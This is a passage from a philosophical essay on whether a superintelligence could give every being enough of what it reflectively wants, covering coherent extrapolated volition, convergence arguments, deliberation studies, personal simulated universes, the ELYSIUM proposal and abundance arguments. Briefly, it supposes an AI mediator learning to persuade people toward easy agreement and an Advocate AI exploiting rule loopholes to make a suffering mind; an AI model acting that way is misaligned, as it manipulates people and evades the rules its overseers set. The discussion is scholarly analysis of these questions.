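The agreement Yudkowsky has in mind also falls well short of unanimity. He imagines the system reporting, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition after perfect extrapolation, and says this might be enough to act on. In a population of 8 billion, that would leave between 1.4 and 1.8 billion people who would not agree. Many of them might still have enough, but the procedure does not ensure it.

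Yudkowsky considers a much worse case, in which only 20% of people turn out to care about kindness. The other 80% might then approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent minds and torture them. He calls this a real possibility under CEV. He declines to have the programmers forbid it in advance, because programmers who could dictate the outcome would be taking over the world. While finishing the text, he also reconsidered his view of compromise and came to think that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the system completely, without compromising with the rest.

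### Would fully rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith made the much stronger claim that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. By his definition, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made their desires as coherent and well justified as they can. Smith held that you have a reason to do something if your fully rational self would want you to do it. He thought that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts.

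Smith's main evidence was the history of moral argument. People once disagreed deeply about slavery, the standing of workers and the rights of women, and over time many came to agree. He granted that stubborn disagreements remain, and thought the only way to find out whether they will end is to keep arguing. The history is encouraging, but argument was not the only cause of these changes. A war ended slavery in the United States, and public opinion also changes because people with the old opinions die.

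Even if Smith is right, some conflicts would remain. Fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances, but those circumstances can include whose child is in danger. Suppose every fully rational parent would want to save their own child first. Two parents beside a lifeboat with one free seat would then agree about what a parent should do, but each would want the seat for their own child. Sarma gives a similar example, in which two people with one apple conflict because they have the same taste.

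In later work, Smith argued that every ideal agent would want to help other agents and not to interfere with their use of their rational capacities. That would remove Fred's wish to hurt Steve, and probably the prude's wish too. The effect on Ada's and Ben's wishes is less clear, since neither wants to interfere with anybody.

Moret is optimistic for a related reason. He expects the models that guide the ASI to "know more, reason better, and be more cooperative" than the beings they represent, and infers that their ethical views would necessarily be better justified and more coherent. But he thinks SCEV would not necessarily arrive at the moral truth, even if there is one, so he can't rely on that truth to make everyone agree.

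His argument depends heavily on the word "cooperative". Cooperative people are good at finding deals and sticking to them, which helps when a deal exists, but Ada and Ben could be as cooperative as anyone has ever been and still have nothing to offer each other. It also isn't obvious that extrapolation makes everybody more cooperative. Under Yudkowsky's formula, Ada becomes more cooperative only if she wishes she were, or if knowledge, thought or the company of others would make her so.

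In his reply to the critic who feared that ants would outweigh humans, Moret described SCEV as serving what beings would want after a process of reflection that "converged in the most coherent way possible". This could mean a prediction about what would happen if they all thought for long enough, or an instruction to choose, from all the ways of extrapolating them, the one that yields the most agreement. If it is an instruction, the agreement would result partly from the designers' choice and would be weak evidence about what the beings really want.

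Yudkowsky is wary of this. He thinks it is acceptable to try a few plausible definitions of what people want and see whether one gives a coherent answer, provided the search is small and never forces agreement where there is none. Some writers would distrust the search itself. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that help people flourish in ways they choose for themselves. It warns against systems that quietly push everyone towards a narrow set of values, and proposes design principles for promoting disagreement.

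### Coherent people with terrible aims

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that people need not come to want the same things, however knowledgeable and consistent they become. Her 2009 paper discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", several of them borrowed from other philosophers, including a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. They know all the ordinary facts, reason without error, and have no other desires that conflict with the main one. Street accepts that such a Caligula would have no reason of his own to stop.

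An ASI can satisfy the grass-counter by giving him a lawn. But it can't satisfy everyone in the group if Caligula insists on real victims and they insist on not suffering. An eccentric can cause the same problem without being cruel, as Ada does with her wish about the lifeless planet.

Smith could reply that Caligula is not fully rational, because he has an aim he could never justify to other rational people. That may be the right way to use "rational", but it does not help the ASI, which has to start from Caligula as he is. It gives its model of him more knowledge, more time and better company, and it takes account of the person he wishes he were. If he is happy to be cruel, and the knowledge, time and company do not soften him, his extrapolated volition is cruel. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation would find any chain of moral reasoning so compelling that every open-minded human had to follow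 it, but he doubts that there is one.

A more promising reply is that nobody is like this. Street herself emphasises how alien a perfectly coherent Caligula would be. Real tyrants also want admiration and company, and they tell themselves that their victims deserve to suffer. Reflection could reveal conflicts between these attitudes and their cruelty. Such inconsistency makes human wishes hard to extrapolate, but it also makes them easier to change. Street's examples are therefore weak evidence about humans, though they show that convergence isn't guaranteed for every possible group.

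### The route matters

These arguments depend on each person having a single extrapolated volition that reflection would reveal. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that there is one fully informed point of view from which a person could compare all the lives open to them. To compare them properly, the person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and what some lives are like depends on not knowing about the alternatives. Sobel mentions an Amish woman who does not know what other ways of life her society offers. Someone who remembers a career as a jazz singer cannot experience Amish life as she does.

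If the fully informed person lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. To avoid this, she could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she might not be able to take in so many incompatible memories at once, and her verdict might depend on how she recovered them.

Carlsmith extends the worry about information to the whole extrapolation procedure. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad arguments. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. An extrapolated self that had read the book would be glad to have been enlightened, while one that had not would be glad to have escaped brainwashing. The facts do not determine which self is the proper extrapolation, and her present values may not either.

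Letting people choose their own procedure for reflection may not settle the matter, because they can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about anything else. Asking which procedure they would choose after reflecting properly presupposes an answer to what counts as proper reflection. It also isn't enough that a procedure produces someone who approves of it, because successful brainwashing can do that too. Carlsmith also points out that a version of himself with full information would need a brain roughly the size of a galaxy. He imagines this being rejecting a world of happy puppies in favour of intricate patterns of light, whose appeal it cannot explain to him. He sees no clear way to tell whether it has understood something precious or simply gone wrong.

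All this affects the question of whether an ASI could satisfy everyone. Let r be one way of extrapolating the whole group, with an acceptable route of reflection for each member, and let sᵢ(x, r) and aᵢ(r) be the score and the adequate level that being i ends up with. A hopeful person could be claiming either of two things:

- for at least one r, there is an outcome x with sᵢ(x, r) ≥ aᵢ(r) for every i;
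- there is an outcome x with sᵢ(x, r) ≥ aᵢ(r) for every i, whichever r one picks.

The first claim is much easier to defend, because it requires only one combination of routes to work. If Ada would give up her wish if she read philosophy before biology, but not if she read biology first, then under the first claim the ASI can choose the order that starts with philosophy and report that there is no conflict. Under the second claim, the outcome has to suit both of the people she might become. If one needs the planet to stay lifeless and the other needs it to have life, no outcome is adequate even for Ada alone.

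Designers who rely on the first claim can pick the route that gives the answer they want. Yudkowsky recognizes a similar risk when he discusses what programmers should do if the first version of CEV turns out badly. He would allow them about three tries at a different starting point, which he estimates gives them 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, but he considers sixteen tries too many.

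Carlsmith allows that idealisation can still be useful, because different routes may converge in the end, or at least have a lot in common. None of the selves he could plausibly become would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that brick-eating would be a mistake for him. That is good enough for somebody deciding how to live, but it helps less with a claim about everyone, since the routes may lead to the same view of brick-eating and still lead to different views of what should happen to the planet.

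Carlsmith also thinks that people may reject an idealised self even if every process of reflection would produce it. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would not have to accept that self's authority. If Carlsmith is right, the ASI could satisfy the volition it has extrapolated for someone while that person reasonably refuses to recognise it as their own.

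### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that people do not share objectives and that their differences "cannot be argued away". They reject the view that a society has some deep common objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that all disagreement is therefore ultimately misunderstanding. They think a society holds together because it has ways of resolving conflicts, such as laws, customs and a shared sense of what behaviour is appropriate.

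Yudkowsky's 2004 text has been cited as an example of the view that reflection would bring people's wishes together, which isn't quite fair to him. He does think that many disagreements rest on error, but he also says that humanity may want nothing coherent. He considers it quite unlikely that there is a single grand theory of what people should care about for everyone to discover.

Leibo and colleagues are probably right about how societies work. Catholics and Protestants in much of Europe stopped killing each other without first agreeing about the Mass. But we can't tell from this what they would want after a thousand years of thought, because nobody has tried it. Leibo and colleagues offer their account as a useful way of thinking about people, not as a measurement of what reflection can do. People can also live together peacefully while many of them have less than enough, so even a society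 with excellent courts and customs might not satisfy everyone.

### Why partial convergence is not enough

Reflection only has to change the mind of one party to each conflict. If Ada loses interest in the planet, Ben can have his life on it.

Suppose a group has some number of conflicts like Ada and Ben's, each between a separate pair of people, and each person has a 90% chance of giving up the conflicting wish after reflecting for long enough. If they decide independently, the chance that neither person in a pair gives up their wish is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so reflection has a 99% chance of resolving each conflict. The chance that it resolves all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, with 100 conflicts, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. These numbers are invented, and people who grow up together do not decide independently. If the same argument persuaded everyone, the odds would be much better.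 But convergence would have to be nearly perfect to support a claim about everyone, because one unresolved conflict would make it false.

It also matters which wishes converge. Laukkonen and colleagues report that large studies of flourishing in several countries find some universal patterns, such as the importance of close social ties, alongside trade-offs that vary with context. If almost everyone wants friends and good health, an ASI has an easier job, but it could probably have satisfied those wishes together anyway. Agreement would matter for wishes that conflict, such as those about planets or what other people read.

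### What happens when people deliberate

Nobody can run Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but social scientists have brought people together, given them information and time to consider it, and measured whether their views converged.

In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought a representative sample of about 520 registered American voters to Texas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion. The participants read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts and politicians about immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of about 840 people answered the same survey questions but stayed at home.

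Some of the changes were large. The share of the Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% afterwards. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Supporters of each party also felt roughly 13 points warmer towards the other side, on a scale from 0 to 100.

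This is good evidence that many political disagreements are shallower than they look. But most of the questions were about policies, which people favour largely for their expected effects, so new information could easily change their answers. No one asked the participants what they would want for its own sake after learning everything relevant. And 40% of the Republicans still held the position that many others had dropped. We can't tell from four days whether another thousand years of reflection would have persuaded them or made them surer.

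Whether people's wishes converge also depends on whom they talk to. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Liberals from Boulder talked with one another, as did conservatives from Colorado Springs. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two sides moved further apart. An ASI that modelled everyone "growing up together" would have to decide who talks to whom, and that choice could determine whether a conflict persists.

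Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested an AI mediator in a study published in *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thinks people can reach agreement through fair and open discussion. Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system produced a revised one in the same way.

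The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. When they compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. Their positions also moved closer together, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that represented the British population.

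The system was designed to find wording that a group would endorse, which is easier than finding an outcome that every member could accept. Two people who disagree about taxes can both endorse a statement that taxes should be fair. The preference for the machine's drafts is therefore weak evidence for convergence. The change in people's own positions is better evidence, but it was modest and came after a short exchange of written opinions. An AI with better models and more time might find much more common ground. It might also learn to persuade people of whatever was easiest to agree on, which would be a failure of extrapolation but would look like success in the data.

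### What happens when people think for decades

Professional philosophers have spent years on moral questions, know most of the arguments and have strong incentives to notice each other's mistakes. If long reflection led people to agree, one might expect to see some sign of agreement among them.

In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers followed up their 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers with a larger one. Of the 7,685 English-publishing philosophers they invited, 1,785 (about 23%) took part. A clear majority agreed on some practical questions. For example, about 75% accepted or leaned towards the view that capital punishment is impermissible, while 18% thought it permissible. On others, such as what to eat, no view had a majority. About 48% thought it permissible to eat both animals and plants in ordinary circumstances, while 26% favoured vegetarianism and 18% veganism.

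They were no closer to agreement on the basic theories of ethics. About 32% favoured deontology, which gives a central place to duties and rights, 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The survey also included a question close to volition, which was whether respondents would choose to be immortal. About 45% said yes and 41% said no.

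The survey suggests that decades of careful thought do not by themselves produce agreement on ethics. It is weaker evidence about whether philosophers' wishes conflict. A philosopher who would choose immortality and one who would not can both have what they want. A vegan and a meat-eater may conflict if the vegan wants nobody to eat animals, but an ASI that could grow real meat without an animal might satisfy them both. Many deontologists and consequentialists would be happy in the same world, though they could disagree about how to use the last of the universe's resources.

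Philosophers are also an odd sample of reflective people. They get published for interesting disagreements, and questions that everyone has settled tend to drop out of the field. They have ordinary human memories and have experienced only their own lives. Their disagreements could disappear in minds that knew far more, or they could be what remains once the easy mistakes have been corrected.

One study suggests that the order of reflection affects experts too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to 324 professional philosophers, as well as to other academics and non-academics. The order of the dilemmas affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. An ASI could avoid depending on an accidental order by modelling each philosopher's reflection in as many orders as possible.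 But if different orders led a philosopher to different wishes, the ASI would have found spread, and it would still have to decide which of those wishes to satisfy.

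## The view that separate worlds could give each being what it wants

If people still want different things after reflection, an ASI could give each person a separate world instead of looking for one that suits everybody. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point, but other writers have made it their whole proposal.

### A simulated universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) splits the problem of aligning AI with human values into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining the results in a way everyone accepts, and building a system that acts on them. He assumes somebody will solve the first part, but he thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes to skip it. A superintelligence would instead build each person their own simulated universe and keep adjusting it to that person's extrapolated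 volition.

A user could be a king, a slave, or a selfish person among altruists. The universe could be unfair and painful, since some people want danger and hard challenges. The other inhabitants could be what philosophers call zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Users could enter as software copies of their minds, which are easy to back up and modify, or they could keep their biological bodies and let robots look after them. Yampolskiy expects there to be plenty of room, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the energy in our galactic supercluster could support trillions of such universes.

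Users could visit one another's universes and pick up new values there. Two or more could also share a universe if they came to accept a common set of values. A shared universe would fit each of them less well than a private one, so Yampolskiy wants everyone who shares one to have a "divorce" option.

Yampolskiy also lists difficulties. Some agents may want to stop others from living as they choose, and they might sabotage other universes or the physical world where the computers run. A superintelligence would have to manage that physical world and allocate its resources. Nobody knows what living in a fake world would do to people, even if they could not tell it was fake. Satisfaction is hard to measure, and any score is easy to abuse. He suggests asking users for feedback inside the simulation, and also outside it while they watch a recording of themselves.

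Most of these are problems of engineering or psychology, which a sufficiently capable ASI might solve. Agents who want to control how others live pose a different kind of problem, because the difficulty lies in what they want.

### When separate worlds are enough

Suppose the ASI gives each included being i a world wᵢ, which costs c(wᵢ) to run, and has R units of resources in total. An outcome is then a list of worlds (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) whose costs add up to R at most. In general, how far an outcome fulfils i's volition could depend on the whole list. Separation works when it depends only on i's own world, so that for some function vᵢ

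sᵢ(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = vᵢ(wᵢ) for every i.

When this separability condition holds, the ASI can deal with each being independently. For each i, it finds the cheapest adequate world, meaning one with vᵢ(wᵢ) ≥ aᵢ. Call the cost of that world mᵢ. Everyone can have enough exactly when

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ ≤ R.

If the sum is within R, the ASI builds those worlds and everyone has enough. If the sum is larger, no other list will do, because every adequate world for i costs at least mᵢ. (If no possible world is adequate for somebody, as when Ben wants a square circle, mᵢ is infinite.)

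If one person wants a monastery, another a casino, and a third an ocean with no land, and these worlds need 10, 20 and 60 units of resources, a superintelligence with 100 units can satisfy all three. The total is the same however much their values differ. Arrow's theorem is no obstacle either, because nobody has to produce a group ranking of the outcomes.

Self-contained wishes meet the separability condition by definition. Wishes about others break it, but this is not always a problem. A father may want his daughter to be happy in whatever way she likes. His score then depends on her world as well as his own, but the ASI can satisfy his wish by giving her what she wants. Wishes conflict when someone wants another person's life to go in a way that person does not want.

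Some things also remain outside every private world, including the physical space the computers occupy and the rest of the universe. The ASI could give Ada a universe of bare rock and Ben one full of life, but they would still disagree about the real planet.

### Wishes about other people's worlds

Yampolskiy claims that private universes are better than a shared compromise for everyone "not valuing decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents", meaning anyone who does not want other people to get less of what they value. The claim excludes sadists, and envious people who need their neighbours to be worse off.

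Yampolskiy's exclusion should cover many more people than those who want others to be dissatisfied. Grace, for example, wants nobody to be cruel in any world. Yampolskiy does not exclude her, because she has no wish to see Caligula dissatisfied and would be delighted if he lost his taste for cruelty. But if the ASI gives Caligula a separate universe in which to be cruel, Grace does not get her wish, even though she never sees the cruelty. A single world with a law against cruelty would suit her better.

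Other wishes fail in the same way. Sen's prude could have a universe without indecent books, and he would still mind what the lewd man reads in another universe. A missionary wants every soul saved, including those in other universes. A mother wants her grown son to come home for Christmas, but he would rather stay where he is. In terms of the separability condition, each person's score depends on somebody else's world, and what they need from that world may be something its owner would hate.

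Yampolskiy closes with the more modest claim that a personal universe is a place where "virtually everyone can be happy". That may well be true. Grace could be happy in a universe where she never thinks about Caligula, but she wanted him not to be cruel, and her happiness would not make him less cruel.

### Communities that people may leave

Robert Nozick described a similar idea, without computers, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks the reader to imagine being able to create any world, including its inhabitants. The inhabitants have the same power, and they can leave for worlds that they imagine. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live. Nozick doesn't allow creators to specify inhabitants who are bound to want to stay or obey, so if a man creates a world in which everyone serves him, the others will soon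 leave.

The real-world counterpart is a framework of many communities that people may join or leave. A community can be as strict as it likes with its members, but it may not force its way of life on outsiders. Nozick distinguishes "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everybody into one pattern of life, from "missionary" utopians, who hope to persuade everybody, and "existential" utopians, who only want their pattern to exist somewhere for those who choose it. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly, and missionaries can preach within it. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them, and Nozick remarks that one can't satisfy everybody, especially if some people will be satisfied only when others are not.

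This comes closer than Yampolskiy's exception to identifying who loses out, because an imperialist may mean well. But missionaries may lose out too. Although they are free to preach, they want converts, and whether they get any depends on other people's choices.

Nozick's communities also offer their members less than a simulated universe would. They consist of real people, so a man who wants to be the abbot of a large monastery whose monks adore him has to find monks who would rather live there than anywhere else. In Yampolskiy's scheme, the monks could be simulated, so the man could have as many as he liked.

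A right to leave does little for someone who has never heard of anywhere else to go. In Archipelago, an imagined world of separate communities created by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, the central government therefore gives every child a class on the other communities and how to leave their own. This is a sensible way to protect children, but it means that parents who want their children never to hear of other ways of life can't have what they want.

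### ELYSIUM

The pseudonymous writer Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, combines private worlds with extrapolated volition. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each human has an Advocate, an AI that represents that person's interests, and people can pool their resources to live together. Some rules apply everywhere, such as "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it", and nobody may use a utopia as a weapon. An Advocate may create new minds only if they would enthusiastically consent to being created.

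Roko accepts that some people have preferences about the whole universe, but thinks these matter less than local ones, such as wanting a volcano lair to oneself. As evidence, Roko points out that very isolated people need little policing. Most human conflicts come from proximity and opportunity, and hardly anyone starts a vendetta against a stranger on another continent.

This is better evidence about crime than about volitions. A man may leave a distant stranger alone only because he is lazy, poor or afraid of the police, and an ASI acting for him would have none of those limitations. The aliens in the thought experiment would also have left humanity alone if an ASI had not begun to act on their distaste.

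Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals a powerful AI should have, replied to Roko with a case in which an Advocate hurts someone without breaking any rules. A devout man wishes nobody harm, but it matters to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. His Advocate tries to punish one heretic. It can't act on him directly, so it creates a new mind, a version of the heretic as he might have become. This mind believes it has a duty to exist and gladly consents to being created. Nobody tortures it, but it suffers horribly from causes within itself. The heretic would regard it as a version of himself and be appalled.

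Cederborg thinks that a clever enough AI would find a gap in any human-written rules. He would rather give each person influence over which preferences about that person an AI adopts. Roko replied that AIs could help negotiate the rules, and that a "cosmic block" could keep the devout man's Advocate from knowing that the heretic exists. Cederborg answered that this would require erasing large parts of people's memories, including every conversation about the heretic. The devout man would also still believe in punishing any heretics who might exist.

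An ASI that was trying to satisfy everyone would have no reason to look for loopholes in the rules, but it would still face the conflict. The devout man's volition requires that someone punish the heretic, whose own volition requires that nobody does. Perfect rules would protect the heretic by denying the devout man what he wants. Making the devout man forget would replace his volition with one that is easier to satisfy. Cederborg's remedy also protects the heretic and leaves the devout man unsatisfied, and he acknowledges that it can't guarantee everyone everything they want.

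Roko also suggested letting anyone stop a computation in somebody else's utopia by giving up as many resources as the computation uses. Both sets of resources would then go to waste, and the idea is that people would negotiate to avoid the loss. Cederborg pointed out that ten people with modest needs could use this mechanism to kill nine people they disliked. If everyone starts with one share, the ten could give up nine shares and live on the one that remains. By the same arithmetic, a 55% majority could give up 45 of its 55 shares to wipe out everyone else, so the mechanism deters only people who have a better use for their resources.

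Roko admits to having no fully satisfactory answer, but thinks most human conflict can become a much easier negotiation over who gets how much. Roko adds that people will probably also haggle over what rights they have in other people's utopias, and that this "could get messy".

### The company of someone who declines

Suppose a man wants to spend his life with Clara, who has turned him down. The ASI can fill his universe with simulated people, including one who looks and talks like Clara. A simulated Clara without feelings may be enough if he only wants the experience of being with her, but not if he wants Clara herself.

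The ASI could instead make a conscious copy of Clara. But an exact copy would have her memories and tastes, and presumably her opinion of the man. If the ASI altered the copy so that she loved him, he would have a different woman who had no choice about loving him, when he wanted Clara to choose him. Yampolskiy mentions that snapshots of a person from different times of life could each live in their own simulation. The man might ask for Clara as she was before she met him, and she might fall in love with him this time. But she would be a new person with a volition of her own, Clara might object to being copied, and the Clara who rejected him would still be living elsewhere without him.

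So he gets what he wants only if Clara changes her mind, or if he would settle for less on reflection. One commenter on ELYSIUM thinks most people would settle, and that hardly anyone would choose to spend long with ordinary humans once an ASI could make custom companions. That seems wrong about parents, since a mother whose child had moved to another universe would be unlikely to accept an improved child as a replacement.

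### Cruel wishes and characters without feelings

Yampolskiy would let a user act malevolently in a private universe. If the victims are characters without feelings, nobody suffers. A user who enjoys the look of cruelty gets what he wants, as players of violent video games already do. Grace may not object if she minds cruelty because of the suffering it causes.

Street's Caligula wants other people to suffer, so a world of characters that scream convincingly but feel nothing would not give him what he wants. Making him forget that they feel nothing would deceive him without satisfying his wish.

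If the characters can feel, Caligula gets real victims with volitions of their own. Under SCEV, the ASI must include them and decide again. They do not want to suffer, so the conflict now exists inside the private universe. Under CEV, the victims' wishes would not count directly, but Grace's would, and it would still conflict with Caligula's.

An ASI might try to create sentient characters who don't mind their roles. Roko thinks that most people with enough resources would want a utopia full of other humans, with themselves at the top. Roko describes being stuck lower down as a kind of "consensual harm". In one example, a man fills his volcano lair with devoted women an AI has created for him. They consent, although other lives would be better for them. Roko sees no clear boundary here and suggests informed consent as the best test, perhaps with a check on how much of a being's existence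 is miserable.

Roko also worries that a ban on creating such women would deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed. Under the condition for joint satisfaction, though, a being that never exists has no level to fall below, so the ASI fails nobody by not creating them. If it does create them, their lives must also be adequate by their own reflective standards. It could design them so that their lives would meet those standards. Everyone would then have enough, but only through the kind of trick that Nozick ruled out when he described his worlds.

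This assumes that the ASI can tell which characters have feelings. Moret's standard is to include beings with a non-negligible chance of sentience, and it would be hard to exclude a character convincing enough to be someone's best friend for 50 years. Yampolskiy's universes might therefore contain far more beings that meet this standard than he intends. A superintelligence might know enough about consciousness to build lifelike characters that certainly feel nothing, but nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

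### The wish to live in the real world

Yampolskiy thinks users should probably forget they are in a simulation, to protect them from solipsism syndrome, the feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. For someone who wants to live in the real world, forgetting would hide the problem without solving it, as the faked pictures did for Ada. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* similarly argues that if a good life means getting what one wants, entering a simulation makes life worse for most people, because they want to live in touch with reality.

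A separate world could also be physical. The ASI could give a real valley or planet to someone who only wants to deal with real rocks and real weather. That wish is self-contained, so the separability condition still holds, though granting it would take more resources than a simulation. The condition fails for someone who wants to keep sharing this world with the people now in it.

### How many people would accept a simulated life

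Nozick introduced the experience machine in the same book as his framework. It would give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. In his 1989 version, you would enter for life and forget you had entered, and everyone else could have a machine too. Nozick expected people to refuse, and he took this as evidence that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

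Most people refuse when researchers put the question this way. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of the 79 first-year students who read Nozick's scenario (84%) chose reality. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% of the 1,642 answers were against entering and 13% were in favour, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. But not everyone refuses for the reason Nozick had in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's study had not accepted the terms of the story. Such people may worry, for instance, that the machine will break down.

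The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were attached to the life they already had. In an experiment reported by The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told undergraduates that their lives so far had been a simulation and asked whether they wanted to leave it. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13% did. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only 50% did. De Brigard concluded that people prefer what they are used to, whether or not it is real. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion as a possible factor.

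Each version had only 24 participants, so the 50% and 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that leaving the simulation meant losing everyone the participants knew, so some of them may have stayed for their friends.

Weijers tried to remove the preference for the familiar by asking students about a stranger named Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and will forget having chosen. About 55% of the students thought the machine would be better for him. But advice to a stranger may be a poor guide to what people want for themselves. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise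 a stranger to enter.

Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 online participants then chose reality for him. Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 explained their choice by saying that it made no difference. The result suggests that nearly everyone gives reality some value, but because Boris would be equally happy either way, it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

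Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences without changing how a person perceives the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants were willing to use the machine and 53% were willing to take the pill. Pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes, which may explain part of the difference. But people who take the pill also keep their real surroundings and the real people in them.

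A later experiment tested how much those people matter. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, had 140 American online participants read a story offering them a permanent place in a machine that serves one person and contains no other real people, much like one of Yampolskiy's universes. He asked them to consider only what was best for themselves, and 42% said they should accept. When another 101 participants read the same story with the added detail that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% said they should accept. Many people who refuse a simulated life may therefore do so because they don't want to leave somebody behind.

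The second version is closer to what Yampolskiy proposes, since everyone would have a universe, and about a third of the participants still declined. That does not mean a third of humanity would find a simulated life inadequate, because participants could only say which life was better, and a person who prefers reality might still think a simulation good enough. They also answered within minutes, and their extrapolated volitions might favor simulation more or less than their answers did. Some of those who declined could presumably be content with a separate physical world, but it would take far more matter and energy than a simulation.

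## The view that wealth and trade leave enough for everyone

The number of people who could each have a separate physical world depends on how much matter and energy is available. Some writers expect advanced AI to produce so much wealth that people would settle most conflicts through compromises everyone could afford, and many of the rest through trade.

### Why abundance makes cooperation pay

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one party's gain is the other's loss. AI could multiply the stock, and he compares growth of 50% with growth by a factor of 1,000. He assumes that the value of resources to each party rises with their logarithm, which makes every doubling worth the same. The table shows the resulting values for parties that start with half a unit each, using natural logarithms.

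| Total after growth | Each party's gain from an equal split | Gain of a party that takes 90% | Gain of the party left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

With 50% growth, a party that takes 90% of the total instead of an equal share more than doubles its gain, but leaves the other party worse off than before. With thousandfold growth, taking 90% increases its gain by only 9%, and the other party still does very well.

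Greed is also risky, because other people resist it. With 50% growth, trying to grab more is worthwhile unless the chance of failure is above 59%. With thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of failure makes the equal split a better bet. This assumes that a failed grab leaves a party with only what it had at the start. Brian Tomasik had already argued more generally, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), that groups with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

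A weakness of the logarithmic model is that taking 90% instead of half is worth 0.59 in every row of the table, so the temptation does not shrink in absolute terms. Drexler acknowledges this in a 2024 article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, but answers that real people do not behave as the model predicts. He says someone with $100,000 a year would be far keener to double it than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million. That is probably true of most people, but it is a claim about human motives that the logarithmic model doesn't support.

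An ASI that already controls the resources doesn't need to persuade rivals not to fight, so the most useful number in the table for it is 5.30. A party with a tenth of the total gets over three-quarters of the gain it would get from half, so even a very unequal division could leave everyone with plenty. In the future Drexler describes, billionaires build starships and the world's poor have orbital spacecraft.

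However, Drexler's standard is lower than adequate satisfaction. In the 2024 *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he aims at outcomes in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. Sen's prude could be a thousand times richer than today and still mind what other people read. Drexler accepts that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict. He thinks great wealth would somewhat reduce rivalry over status, but that the wish for power over others would remain a problem.

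### Satiable and insatiable wishes

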